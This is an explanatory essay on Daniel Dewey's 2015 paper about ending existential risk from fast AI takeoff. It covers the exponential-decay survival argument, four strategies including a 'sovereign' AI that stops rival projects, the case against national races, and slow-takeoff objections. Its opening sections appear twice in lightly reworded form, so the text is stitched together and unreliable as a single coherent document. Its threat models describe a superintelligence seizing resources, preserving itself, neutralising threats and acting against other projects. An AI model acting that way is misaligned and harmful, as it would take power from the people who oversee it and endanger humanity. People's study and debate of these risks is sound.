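# Daniel Dewey's "Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff"

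## Why does the paper say the danger must be ended, and not only reduced?

Daniel Dewey's *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015) argues that if each AI project carries some existential risk, humanity's chance of survival shrinks exponentially until something ends the danger. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Making projects safer would slow the decline but not stop it. Dewey names four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the danger: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own in the world, a human project that AI has made powerful enough to do so, or some other decisive technological advantage.

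On 11 June 2015, Nate Soares, the new executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety), took questions on an online forum. One questioner in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* (2015) linked to a public draft of the paper and asked whether he accepted its "exponential decay model". Soares answered that he mostly agreed with the paper, but did not make clear which part he did not accept.

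The paper became chapter 11 (pages 243 to 266) of Vincent Müller's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which the publisher dates 2016, although the Future of Humanity Institute posted its notice of the chapter on 16 December 2015. Most of the volume grew out of an earlier conference on the risks of AI, but Müller describes two chapters, Dewey's and Mark Bishop's, as new contributions. Bishop argued that there is no good reason to worry about existential risk from AI, because machines will lack consciousness, understanding and insight.

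### Fast takeoff and the control problem

The starting idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, because designing machines is intellectual work. Those machines could then design even better ones. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

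Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who directed Dewey's institute, made the idea more precise in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Katja Grace's guide to the book for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), explains Bostrom's model of how quickly one might arrive. In the model, the rate at which a system becomes more intelligent equals the effort going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Past a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, and each gain then adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom thought this made a rapid rise from human level to superintelligence likely, but Grace found his case insufficient.

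Writers define "fast takeoff" differently. Bostrom reserved the term for a rise that takes minutes to days, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, extended it to a rise that takes months. For Dewey's argument, it is enough to call a takeoff fast if it is over before society can respond. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that in a slow takeoff, researchers would have time to see what kind of system they were dealing with, and public concern might multiply the work on safety by hundreds. A fast takeoff leaves no time for either, so the precautions the project took beforehand have to be enough.

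Whether they are enough depends on the control problem, which is the problem of making a very capable AI reliably do what its makers intend. In Dewey's account, reprinted in Conn's *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (2015), a superintelligent system might find a plan for its task that has terrible side effects for people. For instance, many tasks go better with more physical resources, and such a system would be very good at getting resources that people want for other purposes. It could do this without malice, simply by neglecting human needs as it pursues its goal. If it has far more power than people do, they may be left with almost nothing.

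If takeoff is fast and the control problem is unsolved, a single AI project can cause the catastrophe, and nobody can learn from the accident. Dewey's "risk period" is the time during which each new project could cause such a catastrophe.

### From the 2014 slides to the paper

Dewey had approached the question a year earlier in a set of slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (May 2014). The slides use "intelligence explosion" to mean fast, repeated self-improvement up to superintelligence. They trace an accident in four steps. Someone has a system with extremely powerful abilities to infer and plan. They misuse it by accident. The system then pursues goals that would help with almost any task, such as improving itself, acquiring resources and preserving itself. Finally, it affects the whole planet as it spreads its infrastructure and neutralises threats. One slide adds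 that an accidental catastrophe of this kind becomes likely over many uses.

Dewey then listed what future people might do about it. They might use safety engineering to bring the risk of catastrophic misuse down to acceptable levels, or regulation to centralise or control some kinds of AI research or use. He also listed two "radical solutions", extreme regulation backed by surveillance and a controlled intelligence explosion with humane values. He thought any complete solution was probably too hard to plan and enact because people in 2014 knew too little, so he turned to incremental work to make sure that future people would be well informed about the risk, able to coordinate, and equipped with the technical knowledge they needed. His example was climate science, where he thought simple models had stayed useful for a long time and part-time academic work had mattered early on. He warned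 that the process might take tens or even hundreds of years.

The slides' remark about many uses is in tension with their hope for an acceptable level of risk, because a risk that seems acceptable for one use may be unacceptable for a thousand. Dewey addresses this directly in the paper, counting AI projects instead of uses and asking what could end the period of risk. He had set aside that sort of complete solution the year before. He does not seem to have become confident of an answer. Late in 2015, introducing an overview of the field in *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem*, he wrote that it was still unclear how society could best reduce the risk of losing control of such systems.

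### The exponential-decay argument

Dewey's abstract states the conclusion in words: survival chances decay exponentially until the risk period ends. The simplest calculation with that result goes as follows. Let p be the probability that a given project causes an existential catastrophe. Suppose that p is the same for every project and that the projects are independent of one another, like separate throws of a die. Humanity then survives one project with probability 1 − p, two projects with probability (1 − p)², and N projects with probability

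(1 − p)^N.

For any p above zero, this quantity approaches zero as N grows. To illustrate how quickly, suppose the world runs five dangerous projects a year, each with a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe. The last column shows what happens if better safety work halves the risk.

| Time elapsed | Projects so far | Survival at 2% each | Survival at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | 82% | 90% |
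| 10 years | 50 | 36% | 61% |
| 20 years | 100 | 13% | 37% |
| 100 years | 500 | 0.004% | 0.7% |

Halving the risk per project from 2% to 1% nearly triples the chance of surviving twenty years, but it only delays the danger. At 2%, humanity's chance of survival halves every 34 projects, or a little under seven years, and at 1% it halves about every fourteen years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century at this pace, the world would need to hold the risk to about 0.02% per project, a hundredth of the 2% level. A second century at that risk would lower the chance of survival to 81%.

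Müller, introducing the volume, compares the risk from AI to a single flight with a 3% chance of crashing, which would be reason enough to get off the plane. Dewey's concern is closer to that of a passenger who has to keep boarding such planes, and whose chance of being alive drops below one half by the twenty-third flight. A somewhat safer plane helps this passenger, but to escape the danger he needs to stop flying or reach a plane that cannot crash.

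### When survival does not fall to zero

The arithmetic is correct, so any doubt must concern the assumptions, such as the constant risk. Risk might instead fall over time, because people usually get better at things and later AI projects might inherit safety methods from earlier ones. Suppose the first project carries a 2% risk and each later project carries 10% less risk than the one before. Even over an endless series of projects, the risks then add up to only 20 percentage points, and the chance of survival never drops below about 82%. In this case, the danger fades without anyone having to end it.

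Humanity's long-run chance of survival stays above zero exactly when the risks of all future projects add up to a finite total (leaving aside any project that is certain to be fatal). Risks can keep falling and still not meet this condition. If the hundredth project carries a hundredth of the first project's risk, the thousandth a thousandth, and so on, the total grows without limit and the chance of survival tends to zero. The decline is extremely slow, though. With a first risk of 2%, humanity would still have about a 75% chance of survival after a million projects. A proof that the chance of survival tends to zero is therefore not enough to show that anyone should worry, because the speed of the decline matters at least as much as the limit.

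Dewey had reasons to doubt that the risk would fade this way. He held that projects must solve some form of the control problem in addition to building the AI, and that many may be unable or unwilling to implement a robust solution. If nine projects in ten solve the problem perfectly and the tenth stays at 2%, the example above still has one dangerous project every two years. The chance of survival after twenty years is about 82%, much the same as when every project improves, but after a century it is 36% and still falling. What the best laboratories learn helps only to the extent that the least careful ones adopt it, which seems to me the strongest support for Dewey's conclusion in his own premises.

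## Why does the paper say the danger must be ended, and not only reduced?

*Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015), which Daniel Dewey wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, is about how humanity could get through a period in which any one of many AI projects might destroy it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Dewey argues that if each AI project carries some such risk, humanity's chance of survival shrinks exponentially until something ends the danger, so making projects safer would only slow the decline. He names four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the danger: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own in the world, a human project that AI has made powerful enough to end the danger, or some other decisive technological advantage.

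On 11 June 2015, Nate Soares, the new executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety), took questions on an online forum. One questioner in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* (2015) linked to a draft of the paper and asked whether he accepted its "exponential decay model". Soares answered that he mostly agreed with the paper, but did not say which part he doubted.

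The finished paper became chapter 11, pages 243 to 266, of Vincent Müller's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The publisher dates the volume 2016, but the Future of Humanity Institute posted a notice of the chapter on 16 December 2015. Most of the volume came from an earlier conference on the risks of AI. Dewey's chapter was one of two that Müller describes as new contributions. In the other, Mark Bishop argued that we have no good reason to worry about existential risk from AI, because machines will lack consciousness, understanding and insight.

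### Fast takeoff and the control problem

The starting idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could also design better machines, since designing machines is intellectual work. Those machines could then design even better ones. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

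Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Dewey's institute, made the idea more precise in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Katja Grace summarised Bostrom's model of how quickly one might arrive in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a guide for an online reading group. In this model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first people supply the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. Based on this model, Bostrom thought a rapid rise from human level to superintelligence was likely, but Grace found his case insufficient.

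Bostrom reserved "fast takeoff" for a rise in AI capability that takes minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014), extended the term to a rise that takes months. Dewey's argument only requires that the takeoff be over before society can respond. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that a slow takeoff would give researchers time to see what kind of system they had, and that public concern might multiply the work on safety by hundreds. A fast takeoff leaves no time for either, so the precautions the project took beforehand have to be enough.

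Whether they are enough depends on the control problem, the problem of making a very capable AI reliably do what its makers intend. *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reprints Dewey's account of it. A superintelligent system with a task to carry out might find a plan whose side effects are terrible for people. Many tasks go better with more physical resources, and such a system would be very good at getting resources that people want for other purposes. It would neglect human needs on the way to its goal, without any malice, and if it has far more power than people do, they may end up with almost nothing.

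If takeoff is fast and the control problem is unsolved, a single project can cause an existential catastrophe, and nobody will be able to learn from the accident. Dewey calls the time when each new AI project could do this the "risk period".

### From the 2014 slides to the paper

Dewey had addressed the question a year earlier in a set of slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014). He used "intelligence explosion" to mean fast, repeated self-improvement up to superintelligence. He described an accident in four steps. Someone has a system with extremely powerful abilities to infer and plan. They accidentally misuse it. The system then pursues goals that would help with almost any task, such as improving itself, acquiring resources and preserving itself. Finally, it affects the whole planet as it spreads its infrastructure and neutralises threats. On the next slide he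 added only that an accidental catastrophe of this kind becomes likely over many uses.

Dewey then listed what future people might do about it. Safety engineering would bring the risk of catastrophic misuse down to acceptable levels. Regulation would centralise or control some kinds of AI research or use. His "radical solutions" included extreme regulation with surveillance, and a controlled intelligence explosion with humane values. He thought any complete solution was probably too hard to plan and carry out, because people in 2014 knew too little. He turned instead to incremental work that would make future people more likely to understand the risk, coordinate over it, and have the technical knowledge they needed. He modelled this work on climate science, from which he concluded that simple models can stay useful for a long time and that part-time academic work can be critical early on.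 He warned that the process might take tens or even hundreds of years.

The remark about many uses is hard to reconcile with the hope for an acceptable level of risk, because a risk that seems acceptable for one use may be unacceptable for a thousand. In the paper, Dewey addressed this directly by counting AI projects instead of uses and asking what could end the period of risk, which is the sort of complete solution he had set aside the year before. He does not seem to have become confident of an answer. In late 2015, introducing an overview of the field in *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem*, he wrote that it was still unclear how society could best reduce the risk of losing control of such systems.

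### The exponential-decay argument

Dewey's abstract gives the conclusion in words: survival chances decay exponentially until the risk period ends. The simplest calculation with that result goes as follows. Let p be the probability that a given project causes an existential catastrophe. Suppose that p is the same for every project and that the projects are independent of one another, like separate throws of a die. Humanity then survives one project with probability 1 − p, two projects with probability (1 − p)², and N projects with probability

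(1 − p)^N.

For any p above zero, this quantity approaches zero as N grows. To illustrate how quickly, suppose the world runs five dangerous projects a year, each with a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe. The last column shows the result if better safety work halves that risk.

| Time elapsed | Projects so far | Survival at 2% each | Survival at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | 82% | 90% |
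| 10 years | 50 | 36% | 61% |
| 20 years | 100 | 13% | 37% |
| 100 years | 500 | 0.004% | 0.7% |

Halving the risk nearly triples the chance of surviving twenty years, but it only delays catastrophe. Humanity's chance of survival falls by half every 34 projects, or a little under seven years, at a risk of 2% per project, and about every fourteen years at 1%. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century at this pace of projects, the world would need to hold the risk to about 0.02% per project, a hundredfold improvement on 2%. At that level, the chance of lasting two centuries would be about 81%.

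In his introduction to the volume, Müller compares the risk from AI to boarding a single plane with a 3% chance of crashing, which would be reason enough to get off. Dewey's concern is closer to that of a passenger who keeps boarding such planes, and whose chance of being alive drops below one half by the twenty-third flight. Somewhat safer planes would help this passenger, but he would still have to stop flying eventually to survive.

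### When survival does not fall to zero

The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption of a constant risk per project is open to doubt. People usually get better at things, and later AI projects might inherit safety methods from earlier ones. If the first project carries a 2% risk and each project after it carries 10% less risk than the one before, the risks of an endless series of projects add up to only 20 percentage points, and the chance of survival never drops below about 82%. In that case, the danger would fade without anyone having to end it.

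In general, the long-run chance of survival stays above zero exactly when the risks of all future projects add up to a finite total (leaving aside any project that is certain to be fatal). The total can be infinite even if each project is safer than the last. If the hundredth project carries a hundredth of the first project's risk, the thousandth a thousandth, and so on, the total grows without limit and the chance of survival tends to zero. But it falls very slowly. With a first risk of 2%, humanity would still have about a 75% chance of survival after a million projects. A proof that survival tends to zero is therefore not enough to show that anyone should worry, because the pace of the decline matters at least as much as its limit.

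Dewey had reasons to doubt that the risk would fade in this way. He held that projects must solve some form of the control problem in addition to building the AI, and that many may be unable or unwilling to devote the resources a robust solution needs. If nine projects in ten solve the problem perfectly and the tenth stays at a 2% risk, the example above has one dangerous project every two years. The chance of survival is then about 82% after twenty years, much the same as if every project improves, but it falls to 36% after a century and continues to fall. What the best laboratories learn helps only to the extent that the least careful ones adopt it. This is probably the strongest argument from Dewey's premises that the risk would persist.

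The formula also assumes, for simplicity, that the projects' risks are independent. But the projects may all be harmless for a common reason, perhaps because Bishop is right about machines or because takeoff is never fast. If there is an even chance of that, and each project otherwise carries the 2% risk, the chance of surviving a hundred projects is about 57%, and it never drops below 50% however many follow. The average risk per project, as estimated at the start, is 1%, yet a hundred independent projects at 1% each would leave only a 37% chance of survival. Uncertainty shared by all the projects therefore makes survival more likely than the simple formula implies. Each safe project is also some evidence that the danger was never real. After a hundred, someone who began at even odds would put the chance of real danger at about 12% (if survivors may treat their own survival as ordinary evidence,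 which philosophers dispute).

The 50% floor is not much comfort, because it comes entirely from the possibility that there is no danger. If the danger is real, the chance of survival still falls toward zero as before, so ending the risk period could raise the overall chance of survival by up to 50 percentage points.

Both cases point to a more careful version of the argument, which doesn't assume that the risk is constant or that projects are independent. It uses the risk that each project carries given that humanity has survived all the earlier ones. If that risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, and projects keep coming, the probability of survival falls at least as fast as an exponential curve. This is a theorem, but it doesn't show whether real AI projects have such a minimum risk. That depends on laboratories, governments and the control problem.

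The number of projects is just as uncertain. If the world ran ten projects, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, and then stopped, its chance of avoiding catastrophe would stay at 82%. Projects might stop because of expense or law, or because one of them built a safe superintelligence that kept dangerous later projects from running. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of safely ending the risk period. Humanity then has a one in three chance of surviving the period. Halving the risk of catastrophe or doubling the chance of a safe ending would raise this to one in two. Reducing the risk therefore does lasting good, as long as the risk period has some chance of ending.

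## How would each of the four strategies end the danger?

### Three demands and two resources

To end the risk period, a strategy has to deal with every dangerous AI project in the world, including those whose leaders have no interest in the strategy. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) distinguish local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which cover any AI on Earth. They argue that a local solution can become global if an international agreement spreads it, or if the first AI to use it becomes the only global power. Dewey's four strategies are different ways of making safety global.

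Dewey sets three conditions for any strategy. First, it has to survive government involvement, meaning nationalised projects, regulation or restriction. A private laboratory's plan to build a safe AI and protect the world with it is of little use if the government can take over the laboratory and give the AI to the army. The strategy also has to deal with two difficulties described above, the extra work of solving the control problem and the many projects that may not do that work.

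The extra work of control delays careful projects, which gives careless ones time to finish first. Suppose a careful project is one year ahead of its nearest rival, and making its AI controllable will take two extra years. If the rival skips that work, it finishes a year before the careful project does. The careful project finishes first only if its lead is longer than the extra time that control takes. Turchin and colleagues call the time a lead provides a "safety time gap", and think a project would need to be years ahead to have one.

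Dewey also identifies two resources that a strategy could use: the capabilities of powerful AI, and the incentives and abilities that governments will have to reduce the risk. Governments have an incentive because a catastrophe that starts in another country would kill their own citizens too, and they can act through laws, intelligence services and armies.

### International coordination

Under international coordination, states would act through either a convention that each enforces at home or an international body with authority over AI development. They would have to agree on which projects are dangerous, find them, and close them or bring them under joint control.

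Dangerous AI projects are easier to find if they depend on something scarce. Turchin and colleagues list supercomputers, programmers, electricity and chip factories, and consider the factories the rarest, with about 200 in the world when they wrote. Closing the factories might slow AI drastically, but existing computers may be enough to build a dangerous system, so inspectors would have to track old chips as well as new ones.

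The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear research under an international authority, is a precedent of sorts for joint control. The Soviet Union would not accept it, and both sides went on building bombs. Turchin and colleagues cite Dewey's chapter on the plan when they discuss a shared AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

A ban could start before anyone solves the control problem. A joint project would have to solve it in full, but with no rival close behind, it could take as long as it needed. Coordination also turns government involvement from an obstacle into the means of success, because the law can stop careless projects even if they don't change their ways.

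The law would be hard to pass and to enforce. Turchin and colleagues conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would need much tighter and faster controls and the power to use force. They think it would be equivalent to a world government whose purpose is to contain AI. They see little chance of support for one without a spectacular accident, such as an AI-based virus that hijacks hundreds of aeroplanes and crashes them into nuclear power plants. Depending on such an accident is risky if takeoff is fast, because weaker systems might never cause one that large, and the first accident with a superintelligence could be an existential catastrophe.

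A treaty also has to last. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 61% chance of lasting fifty years and a 37% chance of lasting a century. A collapse would restart the risk period, though it would not necessarily mean extinction. A ban therefore ends the danger only if it is practically permanent, or if people use the time to solve the control problem.

### Sovereign AI

Bostrom distinguishes between several kinds of superintelligence in his book. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range goals. (The term has nothing to do with the more recent use of "sovereign AI" for computing capacity that a nation owns.)

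In Dewey's second strategy, a project builds a sovereign whose goals include protecting the world from dangerous takeoffs. The sovereign improves itself until no other project can match it, and then it deals with the others. The strategy uses a fast takeoff to end the danger of fast takeoffs. Dewey's slides included a similar idea, the controlled explosion.

According to Turchin and colleagues, Dewey considered two ways such an AI might behave. A proactive AI prevents anyone from creating other AIs, which they say it does by starting pre-emptive wars against them. A reactive AI lets other projects run, and only limits their takeoffs or makes sure they are safe. The reactive AI interferes less with other people's lives, but its task is harder because it has to contain a rival that may be improving by the hour. It would need an enormous head start and detailed knowledge of what other projects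 are doing.

Even the proactive kind may not require war. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent AI might gain global power through commercial success, or by negotiating so well that everyone wants its services.

Of the four strategies, building a sovereign AI requires the most complete solution to the control problem. A sovereign AI acts without waiting for commands, so its makers may have no chance to correct a mistake in its goals once it has become powerful. They have to get the goals right and make sure that the AI keeps them as it rewrites itself.

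The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more modest sovereign, an "AI Nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would keep things under control while people worked out how to build something better. According to Turchin and colleagues, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Turchin and colleagues hope for an AI strong enough to police research but weak enough for people to control, though they don't show that such a level of ability exists.

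If a sovereign works, it meets Dewey's other two demands almost completely. Careless projects can no longer do harm, and no government can easily reverse the result. But its makers first need a lead long enough for the extra work on control, and they need governments to leave them alone during that time. Turchin and colleagues point out that an AI in the United States shutting down a project in China could count as an act of war. Other states might attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, if they learned that someone meant to build such a system. A rival AI that was already well advanced might also resist, and people could die in a war between the two AIs.

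### An AI-empowered project

In this strategy, a human group makes the decisions and uses AI to gain the power it needs. The AI could be an oracle or a genie. With an oracle, the group might ask how to detect secret AI projects from their electricity use, how to build the sensors, and how to disable a project's computers without hurting anyone. People would check the answers and carry out the plan. With a genie, the group could order the AI to find and disable the dangerous projects itself.

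The AI might not have to be a superintelligence. Turchin and colleagues report that Dewey thought an AI that does not improve itself could also provide a proactive or reactive strategic advantage. They cite the researcher Kaj Sotala, who argues that such an AI could be enough if it were very good at designing weapons or at military and political planning. It would also have less to do if it were controlled by a superpower, which already has secret intelligence, money and nuclear weapons.

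People who choose this route need to solve less of the control problem than the makers of a sovereign. They don't have to write down goals that will still be good in a thousand years, and they can stop between commands. But this advantage is limited, because a genie that misunderstands a single sweeping command can do as much damage as a sovereign with bad goals. Bostrom suggested that a genie might show its user a preview of the likely results and ask for confirmation, but he noted that a sovereign could be built to do the same. With an oracle, people may be unable to properly check a plan that only a superintelligence could invent.

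The group's own conduct matters as much as the AI's. A sovereign AI with good goals would keep pursuing them, but a group of people might misuse its power, quarrel over it or pass it to worse successors. The group would also have to keep watching for dangerous projects for as long as anyone could start one.

Nationalisation need not ruin this strategy, since a government can run the project itself. Turchin and colleagues see some hope in a large, concentrated effort of this kind. They note that Manhattan Project scientists studied whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, whereas the Soviet Union later exploded a bomb over its own troops. They suggest that the first big AI project might likewise be more careful than its imitators. The sample is tiny, though, and the Manhattan Project was not trying to stop everyone else from building a bomb.

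### Another decisive technological advantage

Dewey's last class of strategies relies on the advantage a state or private group could gain from technologies other than AI, such as nanotechnology (here, the ability to build machines and materials with atomic precision) and whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). These technologies would end the danger mainly by making their owner powerful enough to find and stop unsafe AI development around the world, rather than by shielding people from a hostile AI.

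A technology is decisive for Dewey's purpose only if its owner can find the projects that risk a fast takeoff, stop them without consequences it finds unacceptable, and keep doing so after others have copied the technology. Being the only owner of a powerful technology may not be enough. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from getting them.

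Destroying existing technology is not enough to end the danger permanently either. Turchin and colleagues discuss high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulses could destroy all unshielded electronics. This would stop AI research and cut off much of the world's food supply, but civilisation might later recover and build the same machines again.

Brain emulation is more promising on this point because it could lead to a controlled way of building AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a later guide from the reading group mentioned above, gives Bostrom's reasoning. The group that leads in emulation could extend its lead, and might then develop AI with little disturbance from others. Large numbers of fast-running copies of human minds could do the work on control. The copies might also inherit human values, although a copy could be accurate enough to do useful work but not to preserve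 those values, and human values are not always kind.

Research on brain emulation could also make things worse, because people may first learn enough about the brain to build AI that borrows from its design, an outcome Bostrom thought was probably bad. Even if emulation succeeds, the world may still face a second transition, from emulations to AI. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk of both was unclear.

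Nanotechnology would let its owner stop AI projects without solving any of the control problem. But it would have to be developed before dangerous AI, and its owner could cause a different catastrophe with such powerful weapons.

The table compares the four strategies on Dewey's three demands. Its entries are inferences from how each strategy would work, not Dewey's own verdicts.

| Strategy | Government involvement | Extra work on control | Careless projects |
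|---|---|---|---|
| International coordination | Provides the means, if enough states take part | None for a ban, all of it for a joint project | States must find and stop them |
| Sovereign AI | A serious threat until the AI is running | Nearly all of it, with little room for correction | The AI stops or contains them, if it comes first |
| AI-empowered project | A state can run the project, but rivals may attack it | Enough for the AI to obey and give reliable advice | The group stops them, if it comes first and keeps watch |
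| Other decisive advantage | A state can own the technology, but rivals may attack it | None to begin with, though emulation raises similar problems | The owner stops them, if the technology precedes dangerous AI |

### The case against racing for the advantage

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop highly capable AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a national race to superintelligence is self-defeating. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous. Dewey's third strategy, an AI-empowered project, would need much the same advantage if one state ran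 it, so their argument is relevant to that strategy too.

War is the earliest danger. Nuclear powers refrain from attacking one another because each can retaliate. A superintelligence that could disable a rival's nuclear forces would remove that protection, so the rival might bomb data centres and chip factories, or attack them through computer networks, before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leading state might avoid this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the leader would have no reason to race either. The leader might keep its project secret, but one this large would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

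Even if the project survives all this, its advantage will be decisive only if AI improves very suddenly, because with gradual progress other states could keep up or intervene. Sudden improvement also leaves the least time to develop new methods of control, and the race discourages states from spending money on them. Dewey's argument has the same difficulty, since the fast takeoff that makes a decisive lead possible also makes each project so dangerous.

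The last danger remains even if the AI obeys. Whoever controls it, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A coup would be much easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI would need constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. That would help prevent the project's leaders from misusing the AI, but it would also make the genie more like a sovereign and leave more of the control problem to solve.

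A project would face the three dangers one after another, so its chance of getting past all three is found by multiplying its chances of getting past each. If each chance were 80%, the overall chance would be about 51%.

A defender of the AI-empowered route can reply that its motive is different. Katzke and Futerman argue against a state that races because it fears a rival state. Dewey's project exists because any careless group might destroy the world, a reason that holds even if no other government has noticed what superintelligence could do. If none has, the project might avoid the first danger, at least until other governments found out.

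The defender can also reply that doing nothing is dangerous. In the earlier example of five projects a year, each with a 2% risk, the world runs almost a 10% risk of catastrophe every year. A single gamble with a 49% chance of failure would then be about as dangerous as waiting seven years. This comparison treats every failure of the gamble as extinction, though a failure such as a war or a coup might not cause it. But the reply works only if the alternative is to let the other projects continue, and Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement that would stop them.

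They think an agreement is possible because they see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the others do, and races only if it expects them to race. In their example, two states each get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is more than one in nine. They argue that inspections can give states that much confidence because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

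The defender can answer this with Dewey's third demand. Katzke and Futerman expect the first superintelligence project to be too expensive for anyone but well-resourced states. If costs later fall, there may be many more groups to watch. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent 80% chance of holding back, and a single racer is enough to spoil the agreement. The chance that all ten hold back is then about 10.7%, slightly below the one in nine (11.1%) that makes restraint worthwhile in the example. An agreement between two superpowers might still hold if they jointly policed everyone else, but that would take a great deal of power.

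They might get that power from a joint AI-empowered project. Neither superpower would then have reason to attack it, and each could watch for abuses by the other, although the rest of the world would still have to trust both. This is probably the most defensible form of the strategy, but it is much harder to start than a national project because the superpowers would first have to reach the kind of agreement that international coordination requires.

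## Does the argument hold if takeoff is slow or AI arrives as services?

All four strategies respond to a danger that comes too quickly for society to react. Since Dewey wrote, two other views of advanced AI have become influential. In one, takeoff is slow, and weaker but already transformative AI changes the world for years before anyone builds a superintelligence. In the other, advanced AI consists of many services that each do a bounded task, and no single system improves itself. Both challenge Dewey's premise that each project carries a risk from fast takeoff.

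### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who pioneered training AI from human feedback, made the case for slow takeoff in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He counts takeoff as slow if world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces, doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. Output doubles in roughly 23 years at 3% annual growth, and would have to grow by 19% a year to double in four. Takeoff would be slow if growth rose from 3% to 20% for four years and then jumped to 100%, but fast if it jumped straight from 3% to 100%.

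The argument for a slow takeoff, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated online, is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, with almost the same effect on economic growth and military power. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

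If Christiano is right, a single project is much less dangerous than Dewey assumed. The first superintelligence would appear among many systems almost as capable, whose owners could resist it. For the same reason, it would be hard for a project to get far enough ahead to police the others, or for a sovereign AI to outgrow its rivals. The world would also need a sovereign AI less, because governments could see the danger growing and use their own capable AI to counter it.

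Developers would still have to solve the control problem, and some might still be unwilling to commit the resources a solution requires. But those two premises alone don't imply that the probability of survival decays exponentially. The simple decay model treats each project as an independent risk, whereas in a slow takeoff the main risk may be that many systems fail together. Suppose the whole transition carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and afterwards the world can prevent any new project from causing one. Humanity then has an 80% chance of survival whether the transition includes ten projects or a thousand. That is still a terrible risk, but the way to reduce it is to make the transition safer, and hurrying to end the transition might make it more dangerous.

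Even a "slow" takeoff might give governments little time to respond. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. By comparison, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. In a four-year takeoff, a company might have time to change its safety rules, but governments might not have time to agree on a treaty.

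### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that some slightly worse AI will come first but denies that it must have nearly the same effect. He roughly estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the technology of the human brain but have had less than 10% of humanity's impact on the environment. Christiano answers that AI developers, unlike evolution, are selecting for usefulness, so they should get steadier gains. Yudkowsky replies that the jump from chimpanzees to humans still happened, so a small change to a design can make an intelligence far more general.

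One such case is enough to show that Christiano's second step can fail, which is what Yudkowsky says his examples are for. It is much weaker evidence about how likely a jump is when thousands of engineers are looking for every smaller improvement along the way.

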